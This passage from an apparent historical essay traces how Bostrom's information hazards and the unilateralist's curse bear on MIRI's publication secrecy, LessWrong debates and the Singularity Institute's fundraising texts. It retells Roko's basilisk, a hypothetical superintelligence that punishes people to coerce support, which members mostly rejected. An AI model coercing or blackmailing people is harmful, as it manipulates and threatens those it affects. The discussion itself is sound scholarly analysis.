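| Data hazard | Specific details spread | The genetic sequence of a lethal virus |
| Idea hazard | A general idea is enough, without the details | Using nuclear fission to make a bomb |
| Attention hazard | Someone draws attention to a danger that is already public | A debate about defences against viruses, which suggests to an enemy that viruses would make good weapons |
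| Template hazard | People imitate a harmful model | A bad role model |
| Signalling hazard | An action reveals something about the person | A scholar's reputation suffers because the subject also attracts crackpots |
| Evocation hazard | The manner of telling sets off a harmful state of mind | A vivid account of an event that would do no harm in dry prose |

Attention hazards complicate the study of catastrophes, because a good list of humanity's weak points is also useful to an attacker. Bostrom accepted that research on existential risk could therefore do more harm than good, though he preferred to believe that it helped on balance.

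He did not try to estimate how common these harms are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. The paper therefore gives people reasons to consider secrecy, but no way to judge when it is justified.

### Harm to the world and harm to the learner

Bostrom also sorted information hazards into more than twenty kinds by their effects. Some harm the world at large, while others harm the person who learns the information.

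The gravest harms to the world come from what Bostrom called development hazards, in which progress in a field gives people dangerous new abilities. Many physicists had entered their profession for the joy of discovery, but after Hiroshima and Nagasaki they found themselves complicit in perhaps 200,000 deaths. Bostrom thought biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI might present similar dangers.

A related danger is that research will leak to an enemy. If a country can never keep its weapons secret for more than one generation of technology, inventing new generations faster leaves its lead the same and gives both sides more destructive weapons sooner. Bostrom concluded that a country already far ahead might be safer if it slowed down.

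True information can also do harm when nobody intends it. In one of Bostrom's examples, drivers on their way to a music festival reach a junction where vandals have damaged the signs. Each driver has a two-thirds chance of guessing the correct turning. If the first two cars turn the same way, the third driver trusts them over his own guess, and so does everyone behind him. There is a one-in-nine chance that the first two drivers are both wrong, in which case the crowd gets lost and the organisers cancel the festival. If thick fog kept the drivers from seeing one another, about two-thirds of them would arrive and the festival would go ahead.

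Harms to the learner range from trivial to fatal. Someone who hears a football score can no longer enjoy a recording of the game. A dying mother whose son has been killed in a war may have a more peaceful death if the letter telling her is delayed. Two doctors who knew that Stalin's wife had not died of appendicitis refused to sign the false certificate, and a court later sentenced them to death in an allegedly unrelated trial.

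Blackmail is another case, because a blackmailer has no power over a victim who has not heard the threat, so learning of it makes the victim worse off. Bostrom called this a commitment hazard. The post that Yudkowsky deleted described much the same kind of threat.

### The deleted post

A LessWrong member called Roko published the post, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", on 23 July 2010, according to *Roko's basilisk*, a copy of Wikipedia's article. LessWrong's own later account, also titled *Roko's basilisk*, quotes the main passages.

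Roko supposed that a superintelligence built to carry out humanity's considered wishes would want to exist as soon as possible. It might therefore adopt a policy of punishing people who had known about existential risk but had not given all their spare money to reducing it. On ordinary assumptions such a threat would be pointless, because punishing people later cannot change what they did earlier. But Yudkowsky had proposed a "timeless" decision theory, in which an agent considers how its choices correlate with those of others who can predict it. If people in 2010 could predict the machine's policy, the policy might influence them before the machine existed.

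Only people who had thought about the machine could respond to its threat, so they would be its most likely targets. Merely reading the argument would put a person in danger, so people call the argument a "basilisk", after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance. In his 1988 story "BLIT", David Langford had already used the word for an image that harms anyone who sees it.

Roko meant the argument as a reason never to build the kind of AI that Yudkowsky had proposed. He used Bostrom's vocabulary, calling the machine a "singleton" and writing about "existential risks".

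Other members mostly rejected the argument. Once the machine existed, it would gain nothing by using resources to punish people. It would do better if people believed the threat and it never had to carry it out. Yudkowsky later added that nobody on Earth knew enough about such a machine for it to blackmail them, even if they tried to make themselves vulnerable. A person can also refuse all blackmail as a policy, which removes the reason to threaten them.

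### Why Yudkowsky deleted it

Roko had mentioned that someone at the Singularity Institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky replied with an angry comment, partly in capital letters. He told Roko that thinking in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail people was the only thing that could give them a motive to carry out the blackmail. He said he was banning the post to prevent nightmares and to avoid creating that motive, though he doubted that anyone knew enough for the blackmail to work.

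In a later account on Reddit, Yudkowsky called his outburst foolish and said he had never thought Roko's scenario was right. He had worried that someone might fix the argument so that it worked. He saw no reason to leave such ideas on the site, however unlikely they were to be true, because he thought they could harm the people who held them and could not benefit anyone.

Yudkowsky's original comment partly supports this account, since he expressed doubts in it. But he also wrote that Roko had "potentially" given superintelligences more reason to do extremely evil things. Readers had good reason to conclude that he took the danger seriously, even if they were wrong to think he accepted the whole argument.

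Yudkowsky's reasoning about benefits works better for an unpublished idea. If publishing an idea does no good, even a tiny chance of harm is a reason to keep quiet. Deleting an idea that people have already read is different because the deletion attracts attention. Suppose 1,000 people would have read Roko's post if Yudkowsky had ignored it, but a million heard of it because he deleted it. The deletion would then have exposed 1,000 times as many people to the idea, however small the danger to each.

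RationalWiki, a website critical of LessWrong, was the main source on the Roko's basilisk episode for several years, partly because LessWrong's members could not discuss it on their own site. In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk, and the magazine *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Many outsiders came to believe that LessWrong's members accepted the argument, or that someone had used it to raise money.

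One member protested the forum's censorship by imitating the blackmailer. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, the member described a public commitment to raise existential risk by 0.0001% whenever LessWrong censored a post or comment. With about seven billion people alive, carrying this out once would have caused an expected 7,000 deaths.

*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, written by a LessWrong member after the ban had ended, argues that Yudkowsky should not have rebuked Roko loudly in public if he thought someone might repair Roko's argument. If he did not think so, according to the post, continuing the ban was a poor way to teach people to handle real hazards carefully.

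A commenter on that post doubted that censorship usually backfires, since nobody hears about the cases where it succeeds. The commenter's example was a technology forum on Reddit, where a program had removed every post about the carmaker Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. This is a fair objection to drawing a general rule from one famous failure, but it does not help Yudkowsky much, because he did not act silently as the program did.

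### Whether Bostrom's term came first

The term was available to Yudkowsky when he deleted the post. Bostrom's draft of *Information Hazards* was online by 22 December 2009, seven months earlier. The draft already contains the published paper's definition, its six ways in which information travels, and its passage on blackmail.

There is no sign that the draft prompted the deletion. In his July 2010 comment, Yudkowsky referred to "a genuinely dangerous thought" and did not use Bostrom's term. He used "infohazards" only in later accounts. Bostrom also warned in the draft that "Clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire", and gave the example of *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Someone following the draft closely would have removed the post quietly or left it alone.

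The institute's staff may still have known the paper. A reader commenting on *Information Hazards*, a LessWrong post that linked to the paper, was almost sure of having seen the paper before on the Singularity Institute's website. One reader's memory is weak evidence, and it doesn't show when the institute might have posted a copy.

Bostrom cited Yudkowsky for the observation that people who study cognitive biases can become better at explaining away inconvenient facts, and he counted this effect as an information hazard.

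### From "information hazard" to "infohazard"

LessWrong's wiki gained an entry on information hazards on 14 June 2012, according to the revision history at AI Alignment Forum's *Information Hazards* (2012). The first version credited Bostrom's paper. An archived copy, LessWrong Wiki's *Information hazard*, reproduces his list of types, so the community had a record of the broad meaning he gave the term.

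In conversation the word often had a narrower meaning than Bostrom's. When Yudkowsky described variants of Roko's idea as "pure infohazards", he meant that they could only harm the minds that held them. This meaning fits Langford's basilisk but leaves out most of what concerned Bostrom, such as a recipe for a virus, which mainly endangers people other than its reader.

The narrow use probably spread because the basilisk was much better known than the paper. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* notes that many people who use the term have not read Bostrom's 34-page paper and that some misuse the term. Reference pages have kept the broad sense. The EA Forum's *Information hazard*, for example, gives "infohazard" as a synonym.

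The right precaution depends on whom the information could harm. If it threatens only the reader's peace of mind, a warning at the top of the page may be enough, because the reader can consent to that risk, but a warning will not stop someone who wants to use the information to build a weapon.

### Secrecy at the institute before 2018

The Singularity Institute sometimes left work unpublished for reasons unrelated to information hazards. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser explained that it put little effort into mainstream journals because he thought more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts and the papers on Bostrom's website than read the journals, and because he was concerned about how writers would have to spend their time.

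By early 2013 the institute was deciding case by case whether to publish its research, and its staff used the phrase "information hazard" to explain this to outsiders. They had clearly adopted Bostrom's term, though the caution it described was older.

The caution sometimes extended to very abstract work. Salamon, who later sat on MIRI's board, recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, and it had no obvious engineering use.

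### MIRI's policy of nondisclosure

In November 2018 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that the organisation would no longer publish its research by default. Under the policy described in *2018 update: our new research directions* (Soares 2018), most results would stay internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Soares gave only the general themes of the new research, which involved software experiments and a search for alternatives to the usual methods of training AI.

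Soares called the aim of this work "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He used two comparisons to explain why it was hard to know whether the results would be safe to publish.

Interval arithmetic gives an upper and a lower limit for each answer, so users know how large the rounding error could be, but it doesn't make computers faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, they would make AI safer without making it more powerful, and MIRI should share them as widely as possible. Nobody can recognise cats in photographs with probability theory alone, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. If MIRI's discoveries were more like probability theory, publishing them might lead to more powerful AI years later, in ways nobody could foresee.

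This danger matters less if powerful AI is very close, since new theory would then come too late to affect how people build it. Soares thought powerful AI might be that close, but did not want a policy that was safe only in that case.

Soares's other reasons concerned the pace of research. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. They reported thinking more freely in meetings where everyone understood that nothing would leave the room. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only before publishing it. These were the researchers' own impressions, and Soares did not compare what they produced under each arrangement.

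Soares also thought that outsiders would lose little. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood electromagnetism by intuition and filled hundreds of pages with observations. He argued that most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced those observations to a few equations. The comparison supports his view less than it seems to, because Maxwell worked out the equations by reading Faraday.

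Soares explained the policy using another of Bostrom's terms, not "information hazard". He wrote that secrecy let MIRI choose which findings to develop further "while thinking about differential technological development". This is one of the few institute practices that its leader explained using an Oxford idea. That idea was one consideration among many, and most of the others came from MIRI's own experience.

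### What the policy cost and how it ended

Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get useful criticism from outside and persuade donors that its work was worth supporting. MIRI would also have to deal with the social and practical difficulties of keeping secrets. He said these drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, and that it could do so now because it had more money and saw less need to win over the rest of the field.

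In an October 2021 LessWrong post, "My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR", former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor described some of the harm that secrecy did to people there. She recalled that managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, in case the answer revealed that a secret project existed. She left in 2017, before MIRI announced its 2018 policy, which was meant to make internal discussion freer. But her account suggests that secrecy had also restricted discussion inside MIRI.

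In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the organisation's main effort. Secrecy was not necessarily to blame, since ambitious research often fails in public too. But the report gave no technical details, so other researchers could not learn from it which approaches to avoid. By January 2024 MIRI was prioritising policy and public communication, which require sharing information, over technical research.

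### The case against secrecy

The most serious objection to secrecy is that secret work is hard to check. If a group doesn't publish, strangers don't get the chance to find its mistakes, and it may pursue a bad idea for years. Its members also get no credit for what they achieve, and donors have to take its progress on trust. One LessWrong commenter accused the institute of using dangerous knowledge as an excuse for publishing so little.

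Soares answered that outside criticism had not been worth much so far. He often met people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood what they were for. This is a reason to explain the work better as well as to stop explaining it. He conceded that the few outsiders who shared MIRI's interests would lose something real, and invited them to get in touch or join.

Delaying publication also had drawbacks, because the longer MIRI waited, the less time others would have to build on its results and the more likely someone was to duplicate them. Secrecy also fails if anyone else has the same idea and publishes it.

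In the 2011 paper, Bostrom also raised a political objection to secrecy. He quoted Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives people power and status, and so a motive to exaggerate the danger of openness. Bostrom agreed that secrecy "breeds corruption". He thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard was to do nothing, and that in others it was to publish more, since half the truth can be more dangerous than all of it. People can also put less effort into discovering dangerous things.

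Bostrom set out two positions on openness and did not choose between them. One is that society should decide more carefully which fields of knowledge to promote, and include outsiders in the decision because scholars favour their own subjects. The other is that free inquiry has done so much good that people should accept its occasional harms. He observed that perhaps the best argument for the second position is itself about an information hazard: if people allow themselves convenient exceptions to telling the truth, they may weaken the habit.

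## The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the unilateralist's curse, a problem that can arise whenever several people are each able to do something that affects everyone, even if all of them mean well. For example, if ten scientists know how to make a dangerous virus and nine of them want to keep it secret, the tenth can still publish. The scientist with the most favorable view of publishing decides for all of them, and that person may well have misjudged it.

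### The model

The model has N agents who share an aim: to carry out an act if it would do more good than harm, and otherwise to leave it alone. None of them knows the act's true value, V. Each makes an estimate that equals V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent of one another. If V is negative, the probability that at least one agent acts is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ,

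where F(−V) is the probability that one agent's error is too small to make the act look good.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An agent then makes the wrong choice only when its error is greater than 1.

| Agents able to act | Chance that someone acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 82.2% |
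| 20 | 96.8% |

Each agent is right about five times out of six, but with twenty agents, at least one will almost certainly take the harmful act. If the act is good, with V at +1, a group of five fails to take it only when all five are too pessimistic, which happens about once in 10,000 cases.

The same pattern occurs in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. When bidders compete for something worth much the same to all of them, such as the right to drill for oil, the winner is usually someone who has overestimated its value, because the highest estimate determines the outcome even if the average is excellent. More bidders make a large overestimate more likely. Unlike bidders, who are trying to make a profit, the agents in the model are trying to serve the common good.

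One real case that Bostrom and his co-authors used was the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting. Their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. Bostrom and his co-authors were less sure about the case of *The Progressive*, an American magazine. Its staff pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it in 1979, when probably only four governments knew it. They believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

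The curse applies only when other people could have acted and chose not to. If only one country could cool the planet by releasing sulphates into the atmosphere, it might still decide badly, but not because of the curse.

### The principle of conformity

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias towards acting.

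The simplest way to avoid the curse is for the agents to talk before acting. If the five agents in the example above averaged their estimates, they would wrongly favour the act only about 1% of the time. But they may not know who the others are, and well-informed people often keep disagreeing. If the act is revealing a secret, explaining it to the others may cause the harm they want to avoid.

Agents who cannot talk to each other can adjust their estimates, as careful bidders do when they offer less than they think an item is worth. An agent's decision makes a difference only if nobody else acts, so the agent should ask how good the act is likely to be, assuming that everyone else has considered it and decided against it. The 2016 paper works out a threshold for a case in which the true values of possible acts also follow a bell curve around zero. With four agents, each should act only on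 an estimate above 1. This cuts the chance of an act worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while an act worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

Few people could do that calculation for a real decision. They can instead follow a rule about who decides, whatever they privately believe. "The Unilateralist's Curse" sums this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would make the group no more reckless than one of its members. More acceptable rules are to follow existing laws and customs, to hold a majority vote, or to imagine how a vote would go. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. They settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February.

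In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) imagined agents who each see either a green light, meaning "act", or a red one. The green light is right 75% of the time. Suppose there are five agents, the red light is equally reliable, good and bad acts are equally common, and each act gains or loses one unit.

| Rule | Good act happens | Bad act happens | Average gain |
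|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who sees green acts | 99.9% | 76% | 0.12 |
| Everyone who sees green acts with a probability of 43% | 86% | 43% | 0.21 |
| One agent, chosen beforehand, decides | 75% | 25% | 0.25 |
| The majority decides | 90% | 10% | 0.40 |

Five agents who always trust the green light do worse than one agent would do alone. They do better if each ignores it at random more than half the time, and far better still if they vote. Ignoring it at random helps because a good act produces more green lights, so there is still a high chance that someone will carry it out.

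*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) proves that once identical agents have found their best shared strategy, none of them can improve on it by switching alone. In the second row of the table, the average gain would stay the same if one agent began acting on every green light, but would fall by nearly half if all five did. An agent therefore can't judge whether the rule is worth keeping by whether one breach would do harm.

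*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, adapts a 1998 result by the political economists Feddersen and Pesendorfer to argue that rational agents would not naively trust their own estimates, because each would allow for the others' restraint. Whether they avoid the mistake completely as the group grows depends on the circumstances, and a majority vote would still serve them much better.

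### Vetoes and shared mistakes

The curse also works in reverse. If an act needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic person decides. An act worth +1 that requires five agents to agree will be blocked 58% of the time, as often as an act worth −1 will be carried out when any of the five can do it alone. The permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have this kind of veto, although national interest explains many of their vetoes better than honest error does. Giving everyone the right to block a risky act therefore doesn't solve the problem, because it leads to too little action instead of too much.

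All these calculations assume independent errors. If five agents made exactly the same error, they would behave like one agent and go wrong 16% of the time. The curse would disappear, but voting would no longer help. A shared bias can make voting worse than letting one agent decide. Suppose everyone overrates an act worth −1 by 1.5 units, in addition to the usual random error. One agent acting alone would go wrong 69% of the time, and a majority of five would go wrong 83% of the time.

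A commenter on LessWrong described a social version of the problem. If 90% of a population takes its opinion from one guru, an act the guru approves of appears to have majority support, although only one person has thought about it. Ten dissenters who independently reached the same view might be better evidence.

People who want to decide by vote must also decide who gets a vote. A vote among only those able to act is biased towards action, because it excludes anyone who gave up developing the ability as too dangerous. A vote among everyone affected may be impossible. For example, scientists who had accidentally created an airborne form of HIV could not ask the public whether to publish the discovery without revealing it.

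### Drafts and dates

The idea was circulating at Oxford by 2012. Armstrong's report from that year is an addendum to the main paper, which it lists as "in preparation". Sandberg (2012) explained the results in *Unilateralist*, a message to the Extropians list on 27 December. He estimated that a majority vote would cut the losses of five naive agents to roughly an eighth. He advised making a joint decision if possible, otherwise calculating what a rational agent would do, otherwise picking one person at random, and failing all that, deferring to the group's real or imagined consensus. He admitted that he disliked this conclusion and would rather act on his own.

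The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) still used the old name nine days earlier, and the institute became MIRI early in 2013. The Oxford Martin School, which helped fund the work, lists the working paper under 1 January 2013, though that day may be a placeholder. The journal received its version in November 2014 and published it online in January 2016.

Before it was renamed, the institute could therefore have encountered the idea only in a draft, in conversation or on the mailing list. Any of these is plausible, since its staff and FHI's were often in touch, but there is no sign that the idea affected a decision in that period. Yudkowsky's deletion of Roko's post in 2010 certainly came too early to have been influenced by the idea. It still illustrates the idea well, because each man acted on his own judgement, Roko in publishing the post and Yudkowsky in suppressing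 it.

### Publishing decisions at MIRI and on LessWrong

Soares did not cite the unilateralist's curse to justify MIRI's 2018 decision to keep most research private, though the decision looks like an obvious application of it. One of MIRI's practices risked the reverse problem. A footnote in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) describes closed retreats whose participants understood that ideas would stay private, except perhaps after a tedious process and "with everyone's active support". In effect, each participant had a veto. In the model, five people with vetoes would release a result worth +1 only 42% of the time. MIRI may have found this acceptable because releasing a result, unlike withholding it, cannot be undone.

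The term's use is much easier to document among LessWrong's members and in the overlapping effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. The reading list in the movement's wiki entry, *Unilateralist's curse*, includes a February 2018 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in which Gregory Lewis asked whether scientists who had synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, were an example of the curse.

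In early 2020 the curse came up in a dispute over a LessWrong post that attacked the credibility of the Centers for Disease Control, the main American public health agency, as the coronavirus was spreading. One critic complained that the post's author had recognised that it might do harm and had then published it without consulting anyone. The critic saw this as a clear case of the curse, and worried that a community that could not handle this would also handle AI badly. Other members doubted that a forum post could damage the agency's public standing. The dispute continued in *Thoughts on LessWrong's Infohazard Policies*, where members discussed whether people should have to check such criticism before posting it.

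The model fits this case loosely. Thousands of people could have criticised the agency, but most of those who kept quiet had probably never considered doing so, let alone decided against it.

The exchange prompted Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, to look up the original paper. Davis had seen people cite the curse as a reason for censorship and suspected that some of them were really protecting an interest group. Davis pointed out that the curse applies in reverse if any one member of a panel of readers can block a post. Davis thought LessWrong's voting system might be a better safeguard, because the majority could hide a harmful post. Commenters answered that votes come too late to prevent some harms, such as the publication of someone's home address, and that a panel could avoid the problem by voting too.

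### Dissent and whistleblowing

Hornbein (2020) objected more broadly in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, posted on LessWrong that April. He observed that people there tended to mention the curse when they wanted to stop someone else from doing something. He thought independent action did far more good than harm in most fields, and gave examples such as Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. He thought people who want others to hold back should point to a specific harm.

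Bostrom and his co-authors had anticipated the objection. In the 2013 version they conceded that their principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church and stop promoting the view that the Earth goes round the Sun, which they called "embarrassing for our argumentation". They left Galileo out of the 2016 version but kept the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably opposed leaking them, so an imagined vote would have stopped him.

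They replied that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones. Past societies may also have been so deferential that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independence. In 2013 they added that humanity may have been lucky, having in effect made one long bet on science that paid off. If humanity was lucky, people should adopt the principle now. But if the curse offset excessive deference, removing it would make matters worse wherever that deference remains.

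The authors suspected that deference had weakened in science, where people now win prizes for originality. Hornbein answered that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters are permanent features of human life. Freitas-Groff (2017) had already suggested in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* that people's instinct to conform might offset the curse without their noticing, in which case deliberate conformity would overcorrect.

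In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepted the mathematics but thought that existing institutions already dealt with most cases. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Similarly, most new businesses fail, but society gains when founders ignore the majority and try. He thought the curse mattered most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he counted future AI as all three. Some of Hornbein's commenters similarly argued that technology now lets individuals do irreversible harm on a scale impossible in Galileo's time.

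Whistleblowing remains the hardest case. The model assumes that everyone wants the common good, but an official's colleagues may keep quiet to protect their jobs or hide what they have done. Their silence is then poor evidence that a leak would do harm. The 2013 paper also warned that the principle could help powerful groups hold together, and gave the example of mafia bosses who each refrain from breaking up a cartel. To avoid condemning Ellsberg, it suggested counting the imagined votes of outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the documents published. But the verdict then depends on whose votes are counted, and a whistleblower and an employer would obviously want to count different people.

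## Oxford ideas in the Singularity Institute's plans and appeals for money

The Singularity Institute seldom used Oxford's terms when it explained its plans to donors. The terms appear only twice in total across its mission statements, its 2011 strategic plan and two of its matching-fund appeals. They are common only in a text that Muehlhauser wrote for potential researchers, where he uses them mainly to decide which work should come first.

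### Mission statements

In September 2000, about five weeks after founding the institute, Yudkowsky marked large parts of *The Plan to Singularity* as obsolete. He no longer thought it necessary to start an AI industry, and he expected that a private research team, rather than an open-source project, would build the seed AI. He attributed these changes largely to a better understanding of seed AI. When the institute gained charitable status in April 2001, Yudkowsky added that it was beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects.

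Donations were supposed to make superintelligence arrive sooner. An early description of the project, reproduced in *is rushing friendly ai our best hope of preventing grey goo*, gives a best guess that "our final-stage AI" would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. This guess was "heavily contingent on funding levels".

In October 2002, *Major site upgrade at singinst.org* (Yudkowsky, 2002) listed new pages on the institute's website, including "Why Small Donations Matter" and twelve short articles on subjects such as activism, nanotechnology and uploading. None of the listed titles or subjects uses Bostrom's terms, although his "Existential Risks" had been in print for seven months and Yudkowsky knew it well.

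From 2007 to 2009 the institute told the tax authorities that its purpose was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI and to foster a community of researchers, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2008 a grant from the institute helped to found OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI, led by the institute's research director, Ben Goertzel. Yudkowsky's chapter on the dangers of AI appeared in Bostrom's book on global catastrophes the same year. The grant is hard to reconcile with differential technological development, because careless developers can use open-source code as easily as careful ones. The institute later gave OpenCog less emphasis, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

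The institute changed its mission again that year, keeping the aim of developing safe, self-improving AI but adding "to otherwise improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances". Of the missions on its tax forms, this one came closest to maxipok, although it covers only survival and not the loss of humanity's potential. The word "otherwise" also left room for work on dangers besides AI. The institute used this wording for three years. In 2013, as MIRI, it adopted a mission concerned only with smarter-than-human intelligence, which included building such an intelligence "as necessary".

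### The 2010 summary

For several years the institute's standard short explanation of its work was *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that an AI could be dangerous without hating people, because it might have other uses for the scarce resources they need to survive. They also argued that the first AI able to do AI research might improve itself faster than anyone could prepare safety measures, especially if plenty of cheap hardware was already available to run it. They thought nobody could confidently predict or rule out the arrival of such an AI within a few decades.

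They rejected Bill Joy's proposal to restrict dangerous technologies because a treaty would be hard to enforce, given AI's benefits and the advantage it would give over competitors. They concluded that the institute should promote Friendly AI. Yudkowsky had made much the same case for "selective support" in 2001, and the summary does not cite Bostrom for it.

None of the seven terms appears in the main text, although it cites Bostrom six times. Only one of his works, a 2004 essay on evolution, supports a step in the argument about danger. It is cited for the claim that AIs developed under evolutionary pressure would rather spend resources on reproducing than on supporting humans. Bostrom had proposed a singleton as a remedy for this kind of evolution, but Yudkowsky and his co-authors did not mention singletons. "Existential Risks" appears only under recommended reading, as an overview of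 ways humanity might become extinct.

Oxford made a larger contribution through work outside the seven ideas. The institute hoped to start four research programmes: Friendly AI, models of AI risk, improvements to institutions, and safe "brain emulations" (human minds copied into computers). For brain emulations, the summary relied on a technical roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom published at FHI in 2008.

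### The matching-fund appeals

In December 2010 Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, who ran a software company, offered to match donations to the Singularity Institute dollar for dollar, up to $125,000. Anissimov (2010), in *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, addressed readers interested in "optimal philanthropy", meaning the greatest expected future benefit to humanity for each dollar given. He argued that an intelligence explosion could transform the world for better or worse, and that a donor could help to bring about a good outcome. He mentioned neither existential risk nor Bostrom in the appeal.

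Tallinn, who lived in Estonia, said in the same appeal that he had found no organisation "on my side of the planet" that took the challenge as seriously, although FHI was also in Europe. He may not have been thinking of FHI, or he may have judged that it was not concentrating on AI, which was only then becoming a central subject there. He did not give Oxford's reputation as his reason for supporting the institute.

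The next appeal, *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), uses "existential risk" once, in a list of plans for the coming year. There the institute promised to publish documents "making the case for existential risk reduction as optimal philanthropy", an argument it therefore still had to make properly. To persuade donors in the meantime, it pointed to its papers, conferences and training events, and quoted the investor Peter Thiel, who called the institute "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy".

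Louie (2011), in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, began with recent books on machine ethics and robot ethics and military robot research funded by the American armed forces. He objected that this work dealt with limited uses of AI and neglected how to make smarter-than-human AI benefit humanity. A year later, *2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute* (2012) still referred newcomers to the 2010 summary for an explanation of the mission. Shortly before the institute changed its name, its introduction for new donors still used none of the seven terms.

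### The 2011 strategic plan

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) set out three strategies: solve open problems in Friendly AI, attract people and money, and run the organisation better. It described the institute as the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. FHI also studied AI, but alongside other subjects.

The plan mentions Oxford's ideas and FHI only in describing activities that required raising another $500,000. With the extra money, the institute would run a two-week summer programme to introduce gifted young mathematicians to "anthropics, decision theory, and other relevant research". It might also hold workshops with FHI or a similar organisation. Anthropic reasoning was thus one of several subjects meant to interest possible recruits, and the rest of the plan did not depend on it.

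The idea of existential risk may have had some influence on the plan, although the plan doesn't name it. The institute intended to apply for grants that usually went to people working on the safety of synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Applying for them makes more sense if AI belongs to the same class of danger, but a fundraiser could have thought of doing so without reading Bostrom.

### *So You Want to Save the World*

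Muehlhauser used Oxford's terms far more often. In *So You Want to Save the World* (2011), he said most readers could help best by donating to an organisation "like the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute". He then listed 29 open problems for researchers: ten on how to design a safe AI, seven on what goals to give it, and twelve on strategy.

At least one of the terms appears in nine of the twelve strategy problems, one of the ten design problems and none of the seven problems about goals. Bostrom was thus most useful to Muehlhauser in deciding what to work on. Muehlhauser also cited Bostrom four times in the problems about goals, but for other work, on who counts as human, infinite universes and moral uncertainty.

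In some places the terms are essential to the argument. Muehlhauser asked whether AI was more urgent than other existential risks, and whether synthetic biology might cause a catastrophe before AI arrived. He needed a category containing both to compare them. He also needed the concept of differential technological development to ask whether people should speed up brain emulation. Emulated humans might solve the problem of Friendly AI, but research on emulation might first produce a dangerous AI that works somewhat like a brain. The answer would affect which laboratories a donor ought to support.

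In other places a term adds little. When Muehlhauser asked how to attract more funding to "x-risk reduction", he could have written "AI safety" and given much the same advice. Anthropic bias is an intermediate case, because it is a real technical problem but only a small part of his list. He warned that even an AI with nearly ideal learning methods might draw badly wrong conclusions if it ignored selection effects in its evidence.

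Muehlhauser also relied on the idea of information hazards without using the term. He asked which open problems were safe to discuss, and warned that most of the work on safe design would also make it easier to build an unfriendly AI. He thought people had to do the work anyway, because without it an unfriendly AI was the only kind anyone could build. His warning shows how poorly the institute's technical programme fitted differential technological development, since by his account much of the research meant to reduce the danger would also increase it.

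In their 2012 book chapter "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", Muehlhauser and Salamon gave an Oxford idea a more central place. They argued that human-level AI was reasonably likely this century, that vastly more intelligent machines would probably follow, and that the result could be either disastrous or extremely good. Their practical advice, though not their case for taking AI seriously, depended on differential intellectual progress, their extension of Bostrom's idea. However, the concept organised advice that was already familiar, because the institute had been urging AI developers to take friendliness seriously since 2001.

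### The counts

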